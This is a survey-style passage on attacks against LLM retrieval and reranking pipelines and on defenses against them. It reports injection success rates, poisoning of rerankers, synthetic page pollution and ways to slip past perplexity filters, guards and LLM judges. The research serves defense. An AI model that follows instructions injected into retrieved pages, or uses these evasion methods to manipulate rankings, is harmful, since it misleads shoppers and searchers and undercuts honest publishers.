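Yin and colleagues measured how often a manipulated page gets through every stage. Their shopping system finds Amazon products with BM25 or a dense retriever, and a listwise LLM reranker picks five for the answering model to choose from. For each retriever, the researchers chose 200 queries and edited the product that the reranker had placed tenth or, in separate runs, sixth. Both places are outside the top five, so the system could not have recommended either product without the edit.

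They tested seven attacks of three types:

- *Instruction override* appends a fixed text that tells the model to abandon its task and prefer this product.
- *Optimization by a language model* drafts persuasive text, checks the system's output and revises the draft. CORE-Review and CORE-Reason follow templates for a review and for a set of reasons, while TAP explores a tree of drafts and keeps the most promising branches.
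- *Gradient-based attacks* use the model's weights to find a short string of tokens that makes the desired answer more probable. The three versions are STS, RAF and StealthRank.

The table shows results for products that started in tenth place, averaged over the two retrievers. The last column comes from a test that skips retrieval and always includes the edited product among the ten candidates.

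| Attack | Retrieved | In reranker's top five | Recommended | Recommended when retrieval is guaranteed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction override | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| CORE-Review | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% | 55.0% |
| CORE-Reason | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| TAP | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 56.8% |
| Gradient-based, average of three | 74.9% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

Across all seven attacks, 79.9% of the edited products survived retrieval. For products that started in sixth place, the figure was 88.5%.

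The chance of success is a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{recommended})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{top five}\mid\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{recommended}\mid\text{top five})$$

With instruction override, BM25 retrieved 101 of the 200 edited products (50.5%). Of those, 31 reached the top five (30.7%), and the model recommended 24 of the 31 (77.4%), for an overall success rate of 12%. When retrieval was guaranteed, 130 of the 200 reached the top five and the model recommended 82. The appended text didn't match any shopper's query, so it diluted the words that had got the product retrieved.

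Lost retrievals explain only part of the difference. Of the products that were still retrieved, the reranker put 31% in its top five, compared with 65% when retrieval was guaranteed. A likely reason is that the test with guaranteed retrieval always lists the edited product last, and this reranker ranked manipulated products higher when they were near the end of its input. When Yin and colleagues moved products with an instruction override from sixth to tenth place, the share that finished in the top three rose from 31% to 66%.

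CORE-Reason did better in the full pipeline than in the easier test, where retrieval was guaranteed. With the dense retriever, 197 of 200 products survived retrieval, 145 reached the top five and 118 were recommended, compared with 109 recommended in the easier test. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the attack's template, which leads the optimizer to repeat the shopper's query several times. The most successful attack in the study therefore includes a form of keyword stuffing, which helps more with the dense retriever than with BM25.

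Reranking helped the attackers in one comparison. The researchers gave all ten candidates to the answering model, either in their original order or after reranking. Reranking raised the average success rate by 16.5 points, or by 25.5 points excluding the gradient-based attacks. Passing on only the top five then lowered the success rate by 4.6 points. The two stages' opposite position biases probably contribute to the gain. The reranker favors a manipulated product at the end of its input and moves it toward the beginning, where the answering model is more likely to recommend it.

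Not all of these successes harm the shopper. The researchers balanced the sample by relevance, so a quarter of the products in tenth place were exact matches for the query, and promoting one of those could improve the recommendations. The setup favored the attackers because the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reranked the products, made the recommendations and served as the target for the gradient-based attacks. A real store can also use ratings and sales figures, which are harder to fake than a description.

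### Why the gradient-based attacks failed

The gradient-based attacks barely worked even when the ten candidates went straight to the answering model. With the edited product in last place, each attack succeeded in only about 1% to 2% of cases. The retriever and reranker therefore had few successful attacks to block, although Yin and colleagues attribute the attacks' failure to the full pipeline.

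In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with a different model. They tested 15 methods on 729 items, mostly products, from 83 lists, using the same prompt throughout and shuffling each list ten times. The score was the number of places gained divided by the largest possible gain, so moving from last place to first counts as 1.

| Method | Access to the ranker | Average gain | Moved to first place |
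|---|---|---:|---:|
| STS, RAF and StealthRank | Weights | 0.01–0.03 | 0–10% |
| One persuasive draft | None | 0.05 | 7% |
| Rewrite combining several styles | None | 0.13 | 22% |
| TAP | Rankings | 0.18 | 24% |

Even TAP's gain is only 1.6 places in a list of ten. The same language model wrote both the TAP text and the single draft, so comparing them shows the effect of feedback from the ranker, which more than tripled the gain. TAP's lead over the combined rewrite was not statistically significant.

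The evaluation method had an even larger effect than the choice of attack. Nimase and colleagues scored the same StealthRank texts with two evaluation programs. The average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's own program and 0.05 with the shared one. The programs differ in how they format the prompt, list the products and word the query, and the shared one takes the median over ten orders. The researchers did not test these differences separately, but such a large drop suggests that the attack had adapted to details of one setup.

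A string of tokens chosen for one prompt may do nothing under another, while persuasive prose depends less on the exact wording around it. This explanation is less convincing for Yin and colleagues' result, because they adapted their answering prompt from the papers that introduced the gradient-based attacks. An attacker who knew the exact prompt and competing products might still do much better. *GEO-BENCH* did not test that case. It also gives every item straight to the ranker, so its figures leave out losses at retrieval.

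### Prompt injection against LLM rerankers

A prompt injection can target the reranker as well as the model that writes the answer. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of injection. One gives the model a new task, outputting the attacker's passage, and the other gives it a new criterion for relevance. They tested each on passages that the model had not chosen without an attack. The table shows how often the model chose the passage, or ranked it first, when the injected text was at the end of the passage.

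| Model | Pairwise, new task | Pairwise, new criterion | Setwise, new task | Setwise, new criterion | Listwise, new criterion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 95% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 92% | 94% | 89% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | No valid output |

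Pairwise and setwise ranking were generally more vulnerable than listwise ranking, but listwise ranking lost this advantage in several of the larger models. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable, probably because they follow instructions better, including those in a passage. There were exceptions, such as the smallest Qwen model, which followed the new task almost every time in pairwise ranking.

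Flan-T5 resists injected instructions much better than other models of its size. In pairwise and setwise tests, the 3-billion-parameter version followed 3% of the injections on average, compared with 46% for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters and 56% for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. Yin and colleagues credit its encoder-decoder design, which processes the whole input in both directions before producing an answer. But Flan-T5 was also trained differently from the Gemma and Qwen models, and the study didn't compare models that differ only in design. Flan-T5 also failed to produce a valid list even without an attack, which suggests that it may resist injected instructions partly because it is less able to follow unfamiliar instructions of any kind.

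To measure the damage to a full ranking, the researchers had each model rerank BM25's top 100 passages by the setwise method, after adding an injection to every passage that human assessors had judged irrelevant. When the injection put a new task at the end of those passages, Llama-3.3-70B's nDCG@10 fell from 0.729 to 0.074, far below the 0.506 of BM25's original order. Flan-T5-XL's score fell only from 0.695 to 0.691.

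This is a worst case for the searcher, since every author of an irrelevant page attacks and no author of a relevant page does. The injections were also added after BM25 had chosen the candidates. In the shopping system, retrieval dropped about 41% of the products that used instruction override, so many of these passages might never have reached the reranker. An author can reduce that loss by including the query's words as well as the instruction.

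### How much a reranker blocks

In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) tested a reranker against planted pages that give a false answer in fluent prose. For each question, the attack starts from the top-ranked passage and changes a few words at a time, keeping the passage's embedding in a dense retriever close to the question's and its perplexity low. A language model then adds a sentence containing the false answer. The main test used 3,452 questions, each with one planted page in a collection of 361,000 passages.

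Adding a MiniLM cross-encoder lowered the share of planted pages in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%. The language model received only the top five, so the table uses that cutoff. The last column shows the share of false answers divided by the share of planted pages in the top five.

| Search system | Planted page in top five | Model gives the false answer | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dense retriever | 76.8% | 57.5% | 0.75 |
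| Dense retriever and reranker | 62.4% | 46.8% | 0.75 |
| Dense retriever and BM25 | 68.1% | 52.3% | 0.77 |
| Dense retriever, BM25 and reranker | 54.7% | 41.5% | 0.76 |

The ratio hardly changes. Reranking protected the answer by keeping some planted pages away from the model, but the pages that got through seem to have been as persuasive as before.

Larger rerankers blocked slightly more planted pages. The share of planted pages in the top ten was 68.9% with a 12-layer MiniLM and 68.4% with MonoT5-base. An author who adapts the attack to the reranker can recover part of the loss. When Qian added the smaller MiniLM's score to the attack's objective, the share rose from 73.2% to 79.4%, a little over half of the loss from reranking, but the time needed per page increased from 15 to 42 minutes. Qian did not test adaptive attacks on the larger rerankers.

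Competition from other pages also reduced the attack's success. In a collection of 21 million passages, 74.2% of the planted pages reached the top ten without a reranker, and the model gave the false answer for 41.5% of the questions. The language model was usually Llama-2-7B. That model and the three others Qian tested are no longer current.

Many systems split pages into chunks before indexing them, which is another obstacle for a manipulated page. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a planted page's similarity to the query its best chunk kept. For three earlier attacks, the best of the smallest chunks typically kept only 30% to 34%. A chunk needed about 70% for a reranker to promote it reliably. Their own attack kept 81% by making each part of the page a self-contained answer. An author can also avoid the problem by writing a page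 short enough to fit in one chunk.

### What first place is worth

An author whose page reaches the answering model still benefits from a better position. For *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) collected ten search results for each of 225 products and services and replaced the main brand on selected pages with an invented one. They added no instructions and left the rest of each page unchanged. They then gave the pages to 12 language models and asked for recommendations.

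When the researchers replaced the brand on the top three pages with an invented one, the models recommended the invented brand in 13.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 73.8% (the most vulnerable open model) of cases. The rate ranged from 23% for phones and computers to 82% for restaurants. The researchers attribute this difference to how much the models had already learned about the real brands. Switching off the reasoning step lowered the rate by 18 points in one model and 9 points in another.

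Luo and Chen also edited one page at a time, in a test limited to digital products. An edited page in first place led the two most vulnerable models to recommend the invented brand in 27% of cases, while the same edit to a lower-ranked page did so in only 1% to 4%. A reranker can therefore help a manipulated page's author much more by moving the page from second place to first than by moving it from ninth to second.

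These results show how the model uses a page, but not whether an author could get a page about an invented brand ranked first. Each edited page kept the rank it had earned with a real brand's name and reputation. A seller of fake products would have to earn that rank separately, perhaps by posting on a site that already ranks well. More than half of the first-place pages came from forums and other sites where anyone with an account can post.

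That suggested a simple form of reranking. Luo and Chen put pages from news outlets and brand-owned sites first, shops next and user-written pages last, without considering the text. In six open models, the share of recommendations for invented brands fell from 50.4% to 42.1%. This was a drop of only a sixth, but the method relies on the type of source, which a forum poster can't change by rewriting the post.

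### Pages written in bulk

Publishing many ordinary-looking pages can also affect search results. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated this with 1,000 MS MARCO questions. They began with ten pages from Google for each question and added one synthetic page at a time until there were 20. Either BM25 or an LLM ranker then chose ten pages for the answering model.

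In one version, a language model combined information from the Google pages into new articles and added the pages' rarer keywords. In the other, it wrote an engaging article without those sources and then replaced facts with plausible errors. The table shows how much of the top ten was synthetic.

| Synthetic share of all pages | Keyword articles, BM25 | Keyword articles, LLM ranker | False articles, BM25 | False articles, LLM ranker |
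|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 33% | 42.9% | 45.1% | 14.0% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.0% | 24.3% | 0.01% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 19.0% | 0.09% |

In the last row, choosing pages at random would fill 67% of the top ten with synthetic pages. The actual share was about 80%, a moderate preference that raises the odds of a synthetic page from 2 to 1 to about 4 to 1. Most of the synthetic pages in the results were there because the pool contained so many of them.

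Answer accuracy held steady with the keyword articles, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the LLM ranker. Yu and colleagues call this state deceptively healthy, because accuracy looks normal even though the system has lost most of its independent human sources. Eight of the ten pages may repeat information from the same few originals, so an error in one original could appear to have several sources.

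The new articles may also have ranked higher because they were more often correct. A larger model judged 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the Google pages. If the rankers favored pages with the right answer, the synthetic share would have risen even without a preference for machine-written style.

The LLM ranker rejected nearly all of the false articles, but their errors can't be the only reason. The same judge rated 38.4% of those articles correct, and the ranker excluded almost all of the ones rated correct too. It may have responded to the clickbait style or to the lack of detail in pages written without sources. A copy of a good article with one important fact changed might get a very different result.

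The BM25 figures are also hard to generalize. BM25's share of false articles fell from 24.3% to 19.0% as the researchers added more of them, which could not happen if each page kept the same score. They probably recalculated IDF for each small pool, so every added article could change the other pages' scores. The false articles also lacked the keywords that the other version had taken from the Google pages, so their lower ranking is weak evidence of how BM25 ranks false information in general.

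GPT-5-nano, a small model, wrote the articles, ranked them and produced the answers. It may have favored its own wording in the keyword articles, although BM25, which has no such preference, gave a similar result at the end. Using different models for the three jobs would show how much the LLM ranker's behavior depends on ranking text it wrote itself. The simulation also had no first-stage search across a large collection, so every new page was guaranteed a place among at most 30 candidates.

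### When a reranker amplifies manipulation

Reranking helped the attackers in the shopping system and hindered them in *SilentRetrieval*. Part of this contrast comes from where the pages started, and that part would exist even if the rerankers had identical preferences. Yin and colleagues' reranking comparison put the edited product last among ten candidates, so the reranker could only raise it or leave it in place. Qian's attack had already optimized its pages for the dense retriever, so most of them ranked near the top before reranking and had more room to fall.

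The type of reranker also affects how well an attack works. An LLM reranker can follow an instruction meant for the answering model, especially if both stages use the same model. A cross-encoder only produces a relevance score, so it processes the instruction mostly as extra text. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a MiniLM cross-encoder reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 67.2% to 2.4%. It reduced the success rate of fluent false passages only from 37.0% to 27.6%, because a passage that clearly states a wrong answer can still receive a high relevance score.

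That system had two advantages over an ordinary MiniLM reranker. The researchers had trained it on clean examples from the same subject area, and they added the question to every candidate before scoring, so a planted page gained nothing by opening with the question. A standard cross-encoder without this step would probably let more of these pages through, because it scores a page higher when the question is inserted.

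*GEO-BENCH* shows how much the effect of an edit varies between rerankers. Adding quotations to a description raised its position in all four LLM rankers that Nimase and colleagues tested, with gains of 0.07 to 0.18, but lowered it by 0.10 in a cross-encoder. The most effective edit for the cross-encoder was an opening summary that restated the type of product, which gained 0.29 there but only 0.08 to 0.15 in the LLM rankers. An author who tunes a page on one type of reranker could therefore lower its rank in another.

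A system that used both types would block some edits that work on only one of them. But TAP, the combined rewrite and even the single persuasive draft raised products' positions in all five rankers. These texts make a product sound like a good match for the request, and a reranker given only the description cannot check whether it is.

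## Detecting manipulated and machine-written pages

A search operator can screen pages before a reranker or a language model reads them. Some manipulated pages contain text that doesn't belong there, such as a string of near-random tokens, a repeated query or a stray sentence. Others contain an instruction to a language model or consist entirely of fluent machine-written prose. Each type needs its own detector, because a fluency check can miss a well-written instruction, and a search for instructions can miss machine-written prose that has none.

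Knowing that a machine wrote a page does little to help an operator judge whether the page deserves its rank. A clinic can have a language model tidy up its advice page without manipulating anything, and a person can stuff a page with keywords by hand.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects any passage whose perplexity is above a set threshold. It is suited to detecting gradient-based attacks, which tend to produce strings that nobody would write.

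A long, natural passage can hide a short string from this filter. Suppose a 300-token product description has a perplexity of 20 and an attacker adds 30 tokens with a perplexity of 1,100. Because perplexity averages the logarithms, the whole text comes to

$$PP=\exp\left(\frac{300\ln 20+30\ln 1100}{330}\right)\approx 29$$

which is hardly suspicious. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a filter that avoids this problem. It uses GPT-2, a small older language model, to score the first 1,024 tokens in separate windows of ten, and it rejects the text if the worst window is above the threshold. In the example, that window would score at least 1,100. An author could still place the string after the 1,024th token.

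Fluent rewriting usually lowers perplexity. In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase and colleagues divided the perplexity of each edited description by that of the original. The ratio averaged 9.0 for STS, 4.3 for StealthRank and 1.6 for RAF, whose search also rewards readable text, but only about 0.8 for TAP and 0.43 for the rewrite that combined several styles. A perplexity filter is therefore best at catching the gradient-based strings, which had little effect on the LLM rankers.

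*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) reports that such a filter does poorly against rewrites that keep a document's facts. It flagged 15 of 616 manipulated documents (2.4%) and 252 of 5,544 unmanipulated ones (4.5%). Only 5.6% of the flagged documents were manipulated, compared with the 10% expected from picking documents at random. The filter removed eight manipulated documents from the reranker's top five, but four others moved up as it rejected other candidates, so the total fell only from 345 to 341.

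*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested planted passages written by language models. In a collection of financial questions and answers, these were more fluent than the honest passages, so the usual filter for high perplexity missed them all. Rejecting unusually predictable (low-perplexity) text instead would have penalized the most reliable honest passages. On Natural Questions, the planted passages had an average perplexity of 12.2 and varied little, while the honest ones averaged 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1. The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random planted passage looks more suspicious than a random honest one, was 0.548, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

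### Classifiers for inserted text

A trained classifier can learn signs of manipulation other than unpredictable wording. In an early test cited by Tamber and Lin, Xuanang Chen and colleagues trained classifiers in 2023 to recognize several published attacks on ranking models. The classifiers worked only on the kinds of manipulation they had seen in training.

Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers on a broader mixture, made with the same insertions of queries, keywords and stray sentences they had tried on rerankers. The classifiers differed only in the stray sentences used for training, which were ordinary sentences from MS MARCO for one and hateful sentences from the ToxiGen dataset for the other. The table gives their error rates on three collections.

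| Stray sentences in training | Test collection | Honest passages flagged | Inserted queries missed | Ordinary sentences missed | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | TREC 2019 | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary | Financial questions | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary | COVID-19 research | 1.4% | 0.2% | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Hateful | TREC 2019 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 26.3% | 0.5% |
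| Hateful | Financial questions | 12.6% | 3.0% | 12.9% | 0.4% |
| Hateful | COVID-19 research | 1.2% | 1.0% | 23.7% | 5.3% |

The classifier trained on ordinary sentences did fairly well, although Tamber and Lin present these results as evidence that detection is hard. On most collections it missed only about 1% of hateful sentences, even though its training data contained none. Its clearest failure was on COVID-19 research, where it missed roughly ten times as many stray sentences as on the TREC queries.

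The classifier trained on hateful sentences generalized much worse. It missed about a quarter of the ordinary stray sentences even on the TREC queries. It also flagged one in eight unmanipulated financial passages, and Tamber and Lin suspect this is because forum users sometimes write coarsely. When the queries were scientific claims, it missed 11.6% of the inserted ones. A claim may be harder to spot than a question because it reads like any other sentence in the passage.

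These tests covered unfamiliar topics and some unfamiliar sentences, but the advertisements were inserted the same way as in training, and no author revised a passage to evade the classifier. An author could use a language model to work the advertisement into the surrounding paragraph, which would remove the abrupt change of subject.

Tamber and Lin also tried to make GPT-4o a more careful judge. They told it to give a 0 to passages with harmful, irrelevant content, and not to give a 3 to passages with random content. On the 2019 queries, the share of passages with ordinary stray sentences that got a 3 fell from 42.5% to 9.8%. Most still got a 2, the grade that suits such passages. The share of passages with hateful sentences that got at least a 2 fell from 76.9% to 16.9%. The new prompt also made the grades less accurate overall, as their average difference from human grades rose from 0.56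 to 0.64 points.

### Guards against prompt injection

A guard is a model that screens text before another model reads it. Yin and colleagues tested three ready-made guards on the seven attacks from their shopping experiment. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard mainly screen for harmful content, while Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller model with 86 million parameters, looks for prompt injection. Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned Prompt Guard on examples from 104 queries and tested it on other queries.

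They measured performance by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of manipulated pages that the guard catches:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table shows F1 on equal numbers of manipulated and clean products.

| Attack | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Prompt Guard 2, fine-tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction override | 21.0% | 1.5% | 95.6% | 98.6% |
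| CORE-Review | 11.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 98.1% |
| CORE-Reason | 11.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 98.6% |
| TAP | 19.7% | 42.3% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| STS | 73.8% | 1.5% | 80.6% | 98.6% |
| RAF | 21.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 90.4% |
| StealthRank | 25.7% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 98.4% |

Before fine-tuning, Prompt Guard caught most instruction overrides but almost none of the CORE texts, the two most successful attacks in the full pipeline. This makes sense because a glowing review contains no instructions for the model.

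The paper reports the fine-tuned guard's average F1 as 96.9% in its results section and 97.3% in its introduction. Yin and colleagues' claim that the guard detects every attack holds for the seven attack types but not for every page. The F1 scores and false-alarm figures imply that it caught about 94% of the TAP texts and 85% of the RAF texts.

All seven attack types in the test were also in the guard's training data. Yin and colleagues kept the training and test queries separate, so the test products were new, but the same attack programs produced texts for both sets. The example texts that guide CORE, for instance, have bold headings that begin with words like "Understanding" and "Explaining", and end with a final recommendation. A guard could learn to recognize that layout, and an author could remove it by adding one line to the prompt. The study did not leave one attack out of the training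 data and then test on it, which would have shown how much the guard had learned about manipulation in general. It also did not test the guard against authors who knew about it.

### When manipulated pages are rare

Testing a detector on equal numbers of manipulated and clean pages makes it look more useful than it would be in practice. When Yin and colleagues tested the fine-tuned guard on lists where about one product in ten was manipulated, its F1 fell to 81.2%, and 29% of its alarms were false. They attribute this to the larger number of clean products, which explains most of the change. At that ratio, if a detector catches 97% of manipulated products and wrongly flags 3% of clean ones, about 22% of its alarms will be false.

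On the open web, manipulated pages may be rarer still. As an illustration, take a million pages of which 1% are manipulated, and a detector with the same 97% recall and 3% false-alarm rate. It flags 9,700 of the 10,000 manipulated pages and 29,700 of the 990,000 honest ones. That makes 39,400 alarms, of which about a quarter are correct:

$$P=\frac{9{,}700}{9{,}700+29{,}700}\approx 0.246$$

Deleting every flagged page would remove three honest pages for each manipulated one. For 90% of flagged pages to be manipulated at the same recall, the detector could flag only about 0.11% of honest pages. An operator can avoid some of this damage by demoting flagged pages or having a person review them. The operator could also run the detector only where manipulation is profitable, such as on searches for popular products. If 10% of the pages in those searches were manipulated, about 78% of the flagged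 pages would be manipulated.

### Three filters against fifteen methods

*GEO-BENCH* gives a better idea of what a filter achieves, because Nimase and colleagues measured how much rank an author still gained after filtering. Besides perplexity, they tested two filters:

- a keyword filter with 24 words and 54 phrases, such as "best" and "top choice", and
- a language-model judge, Qwen2.5-14B, which estimated whether a description contained text meant to influence a ranking system instead of informing a buyer.

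They set the judge to flag 6% of the original descriptions, about the same share as the keyword filter flagged. If a filter flagged an edit, the product went back to its original text and gained nothing. A gain of 1 means a move from last place to first.

| Method | Judge flags | Gain, no filter | Gain after judge | Gain after keyword filter | Gain after either |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StealthRank | 100% | 0.031 | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
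| TAP, written by Llama | 60% | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| TAP, written by Qwen | 22% | 0.177 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Combined rewrite | 31% | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 76% | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
| Added statistics | 74% | 0.090 | 0.021 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| Authoritative tone | 10% | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

The last column shows the effect of rejecting an edit if either filter flags it, with the judge adjusted so that the two filters together flag about 10% of originals. Using both filters removed much more of the gain than using the judge alone, because they catch different edits. The keyword filter flagged 74% of the combined rewrites, because they often use promotional words, but only 19% of the texts with added statistics.

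A filter can have a high AUC and still miss most manipulated pages. The judge's AUC for the combined rewrite was 0.91, but it flagged only 31% of these texts at the chosen threshold. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including ones no operator could use because they would flag half of all legitimate pages.

The judge also can't separate useful edits from deceptive ones. It flagged about three quarters of the descriptions with added quotations or statistics, but it could not check whether a statistic was true. A seller who added an accurate battery life could therefore be flagged more readily than one who only adopted a confident tone.

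Thresholds did not transfer well between datasets. When Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold to flag 5% of originals in four datasets, it flagged 43% of the 30 originals in the fifth. The keyword filter flagged 20% of originals in the dataset that included news and debate articles, where words such as "first" and "must" are common.

In *GEO-BENCH*, switching the model that wrote the TAP texts from Llama to Qwen cut the share the judge flagged from 60% to 22%, with almost no loss of rank. The judge was the same Qwen model, so it may have been less likely to flag text in its own style. No author in the study tried to evade the judge, but one who discovered this could switch models deliberately.

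An author who can see a detector's verdicts can also keep trying drafts until one passes. TAP already scores an average of 37 drafts for each product. If a detector catches 97% of drafts and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 37 gets through is 1 − 0.97³⁷, or about 68%. Real errors are probably not independent, and the surviving draft must still rank well. But a writer who learned from each rejection could do better than chance, so a 97% detection rate on fixed texts is weak evidence of how often the detector would catch an author who adapts.

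### Detecting machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text often look for low perplexity or other patterns typical of language models, so paraphrasing is an obvious way to evade them. In 2023, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues found that a paraphrasing model could get most machine-written text past several detectors of the time.

These detectors can also mistake human writing for machine-written text. Weixin Liang and colleagues reported in the same year that seven detectors, on average, flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. The essays used a narrower range of words, which made them more predictable. Both findings predate current language models and detectors, so they show how detection can fail but don't establish today's error rates.

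Even a perfect detector of machine writing would not identify false claims. *VerTox* (2026) gives an example from the financial collection, in which a machine-written passage described a "Fair Tax" policy plausibly but falsely and outranked an honest passage. A reader would need to know something about tax policy to notice the error, and a detector would need similar knowledge or a reliable source to check against.

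### Evidence from outside the text

An operator can compare a page with information that its author doesn't control. *SCI-Defense* does this for products by looking for star ratings or superlatives in the description that contradict the product's rating field. It combines this check with signs of keyword stuffing, such as an unusually high density of query words compared with the other candidates.

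Google researchers have gone further by looking at who publishes the content and how. Montti (2026), in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*, reported on this work in June. The system finds groups of accounts that flood a video platform with mass-produced AI content. Mathur, Liu and colleagues, in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, explain that it has two main parts:

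- One part groups accounts that the same person or program probably controls, using technical signals and patterns of activity over time.
- The other rates the content, including transcripts, titles and images, along with how soon a new channel uploads its first video and how quickly the rest follow.

The system targets groups of accounts that both appear linked and publish similar synthetic content. Mathur and colleagues intend this requirement to protect individual creators who use AI tools. It also makes rewriting less useful to a spammer, because a thousand differently worded scripts can still come from one set of accounts.

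The content classifier's automatic decisions against a channel had 95% precision for both synthetic narrated stories and sexual content. Recall was 83% for synthetic narrated stories and 68% for sexual content. Precision depends on how common the abuse was in the test data, but Mathur and colleagues do not report how common it was. They give an overturn rate below 1%, which leaves out wrong decisions that nobody reversed.

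The project's abstract (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months. The groups averaged 2.6 channels, so most must have been small. The spammers were active and could respond to removals, which made this a harder test than a fixed test set. But the totals don't show how many groups escaped or whether spammers learned to vary their devices and timing.

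A related Google system uses several AI agents to investigate suspicious groups of channels (Vennick, *Google uses AI to hunt video spam through upload times*, September 2026). *The Synthetic Gap*, by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, gives the example of channels that all use the same operating system version and upload within the same five seconds. It lists accuracy, new types of abuse found and time saved as measures of success, but gives no accuracy figures.

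Web search has less of this evidence, because a search engine that crawls someone else's website usually can't see the device and network behind each page, as a video platform can for each upload. It can still compare links, hosting and publication dates. Google says that its web spam systems use machine learning to find patterns and connections among sites that look legitimate at first, though it doesn't say how often those systems are right. Such methods are better at catching networks of sites than a lone seller who rewrites one product description, because that seller leaves no network to find.

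## Changing the ranker: training, guarantees and edits to its internals

An operator who doesn't want to depend on filters can change the ranker during training, at scoring time or by editing the trained model, so that surface cues raise a page's score less. Each change may make the ranker worse at ordinary ranking, because the cues that authors exploit are also evidence of relevance.

The strength of that evidence depends on how often authors paste queries into irrelevant passages. Suppose that 20% of relevant passages contain the whole query and only 1% of irrelevant ones do. Finding the query in a passage then multiplies the odds of relevance by 20, and a ranker that adds up evidence on a log scale should raise the score by ln 20, or about 3.0. If authors paste the query into irrelevant passages until 10% of them contain it, the odds only double, and the right increase is ln 2, or about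 0.7. Lowering the weight to match makes the ranker harder to exploit but less accurate on subjects where nobody pastes in queries.

### Training on attacked text

Adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, teaches a model with manipulated examples and their correct labels. In its general form, it looks for the weights *θ* that minimize the loss under the worst small change *δ* to each input:

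$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Adversarial training can make small changes to a word's vector, since the word itself can't be changed by a tiny amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds a harmful change in small steps and pulls the vector back whenever the total change exceeds a limit, *ε*. The shifted vector usually corresponds to no real word, and an author who adds a whole query to a document makes a much larger change. Another option is to train on text produced by a known attack, which prepares the model for that attack but not necessarily for others.

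Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, compared both kinds of training with their own masking method. They attacked a BERT cross-encoder on the TREC 2019 queries in four ways. Keyword stuffing put the query at the start of the passage. Collision added text that the model mistakes for a relevant passage, PAT added a short trigger phrase chosen to fit its context, and PRADA replaced words. The table shows how often each attack got a passage into the top ten.

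| Ranker | Keyword stuffing | Collision | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, no defense | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| PGD training | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Training on PAT attacks | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| Masking 30% of words | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| Masking 60% of words | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| Masking 90% of words | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

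The paper labels these figures as defense success but discusses them as attack success, and only the second reading fits its conclusions. The percentages correspond to 41 or 42 trials per cell, so one success changes a figure by 2.4 points.

PGD training halved PRADA's success, perhaps because swapping a word for a similar one resembles a small shift in its vector. It helped much less against keyword stuffing and made the model more vulnerable to Collision. Training on PAT attacks had almost no effect on PAT, apparently preventing one success out of twelve, though it considerably reduced the success of keyword stuffing. PGD training also lowered nDCG@10 on ordinary TREC 2019 passages from 0.710 to 0.668. The paper does not report nDCG@10 after training on PAT, and it did not test an author who adapted to either kind of training.

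### Balancing the negative examples

Training can also remove a cue's predictive value without using attacks. Huang and colleagues reduced a dense retriever's preference for machine-written text by drawing its negative examples from passages marked as relevant to other queries. These passages are about as polished as the right answers.

The average preference fell from −0.097 to −0.023, but this overstates the improvement because preferences for human text on some datasets canceled preferences for machine text on others. Across training runs with three random seeds, the average absolute preference fell by about half, from 0.085–0.099 to 0.041–0.053.

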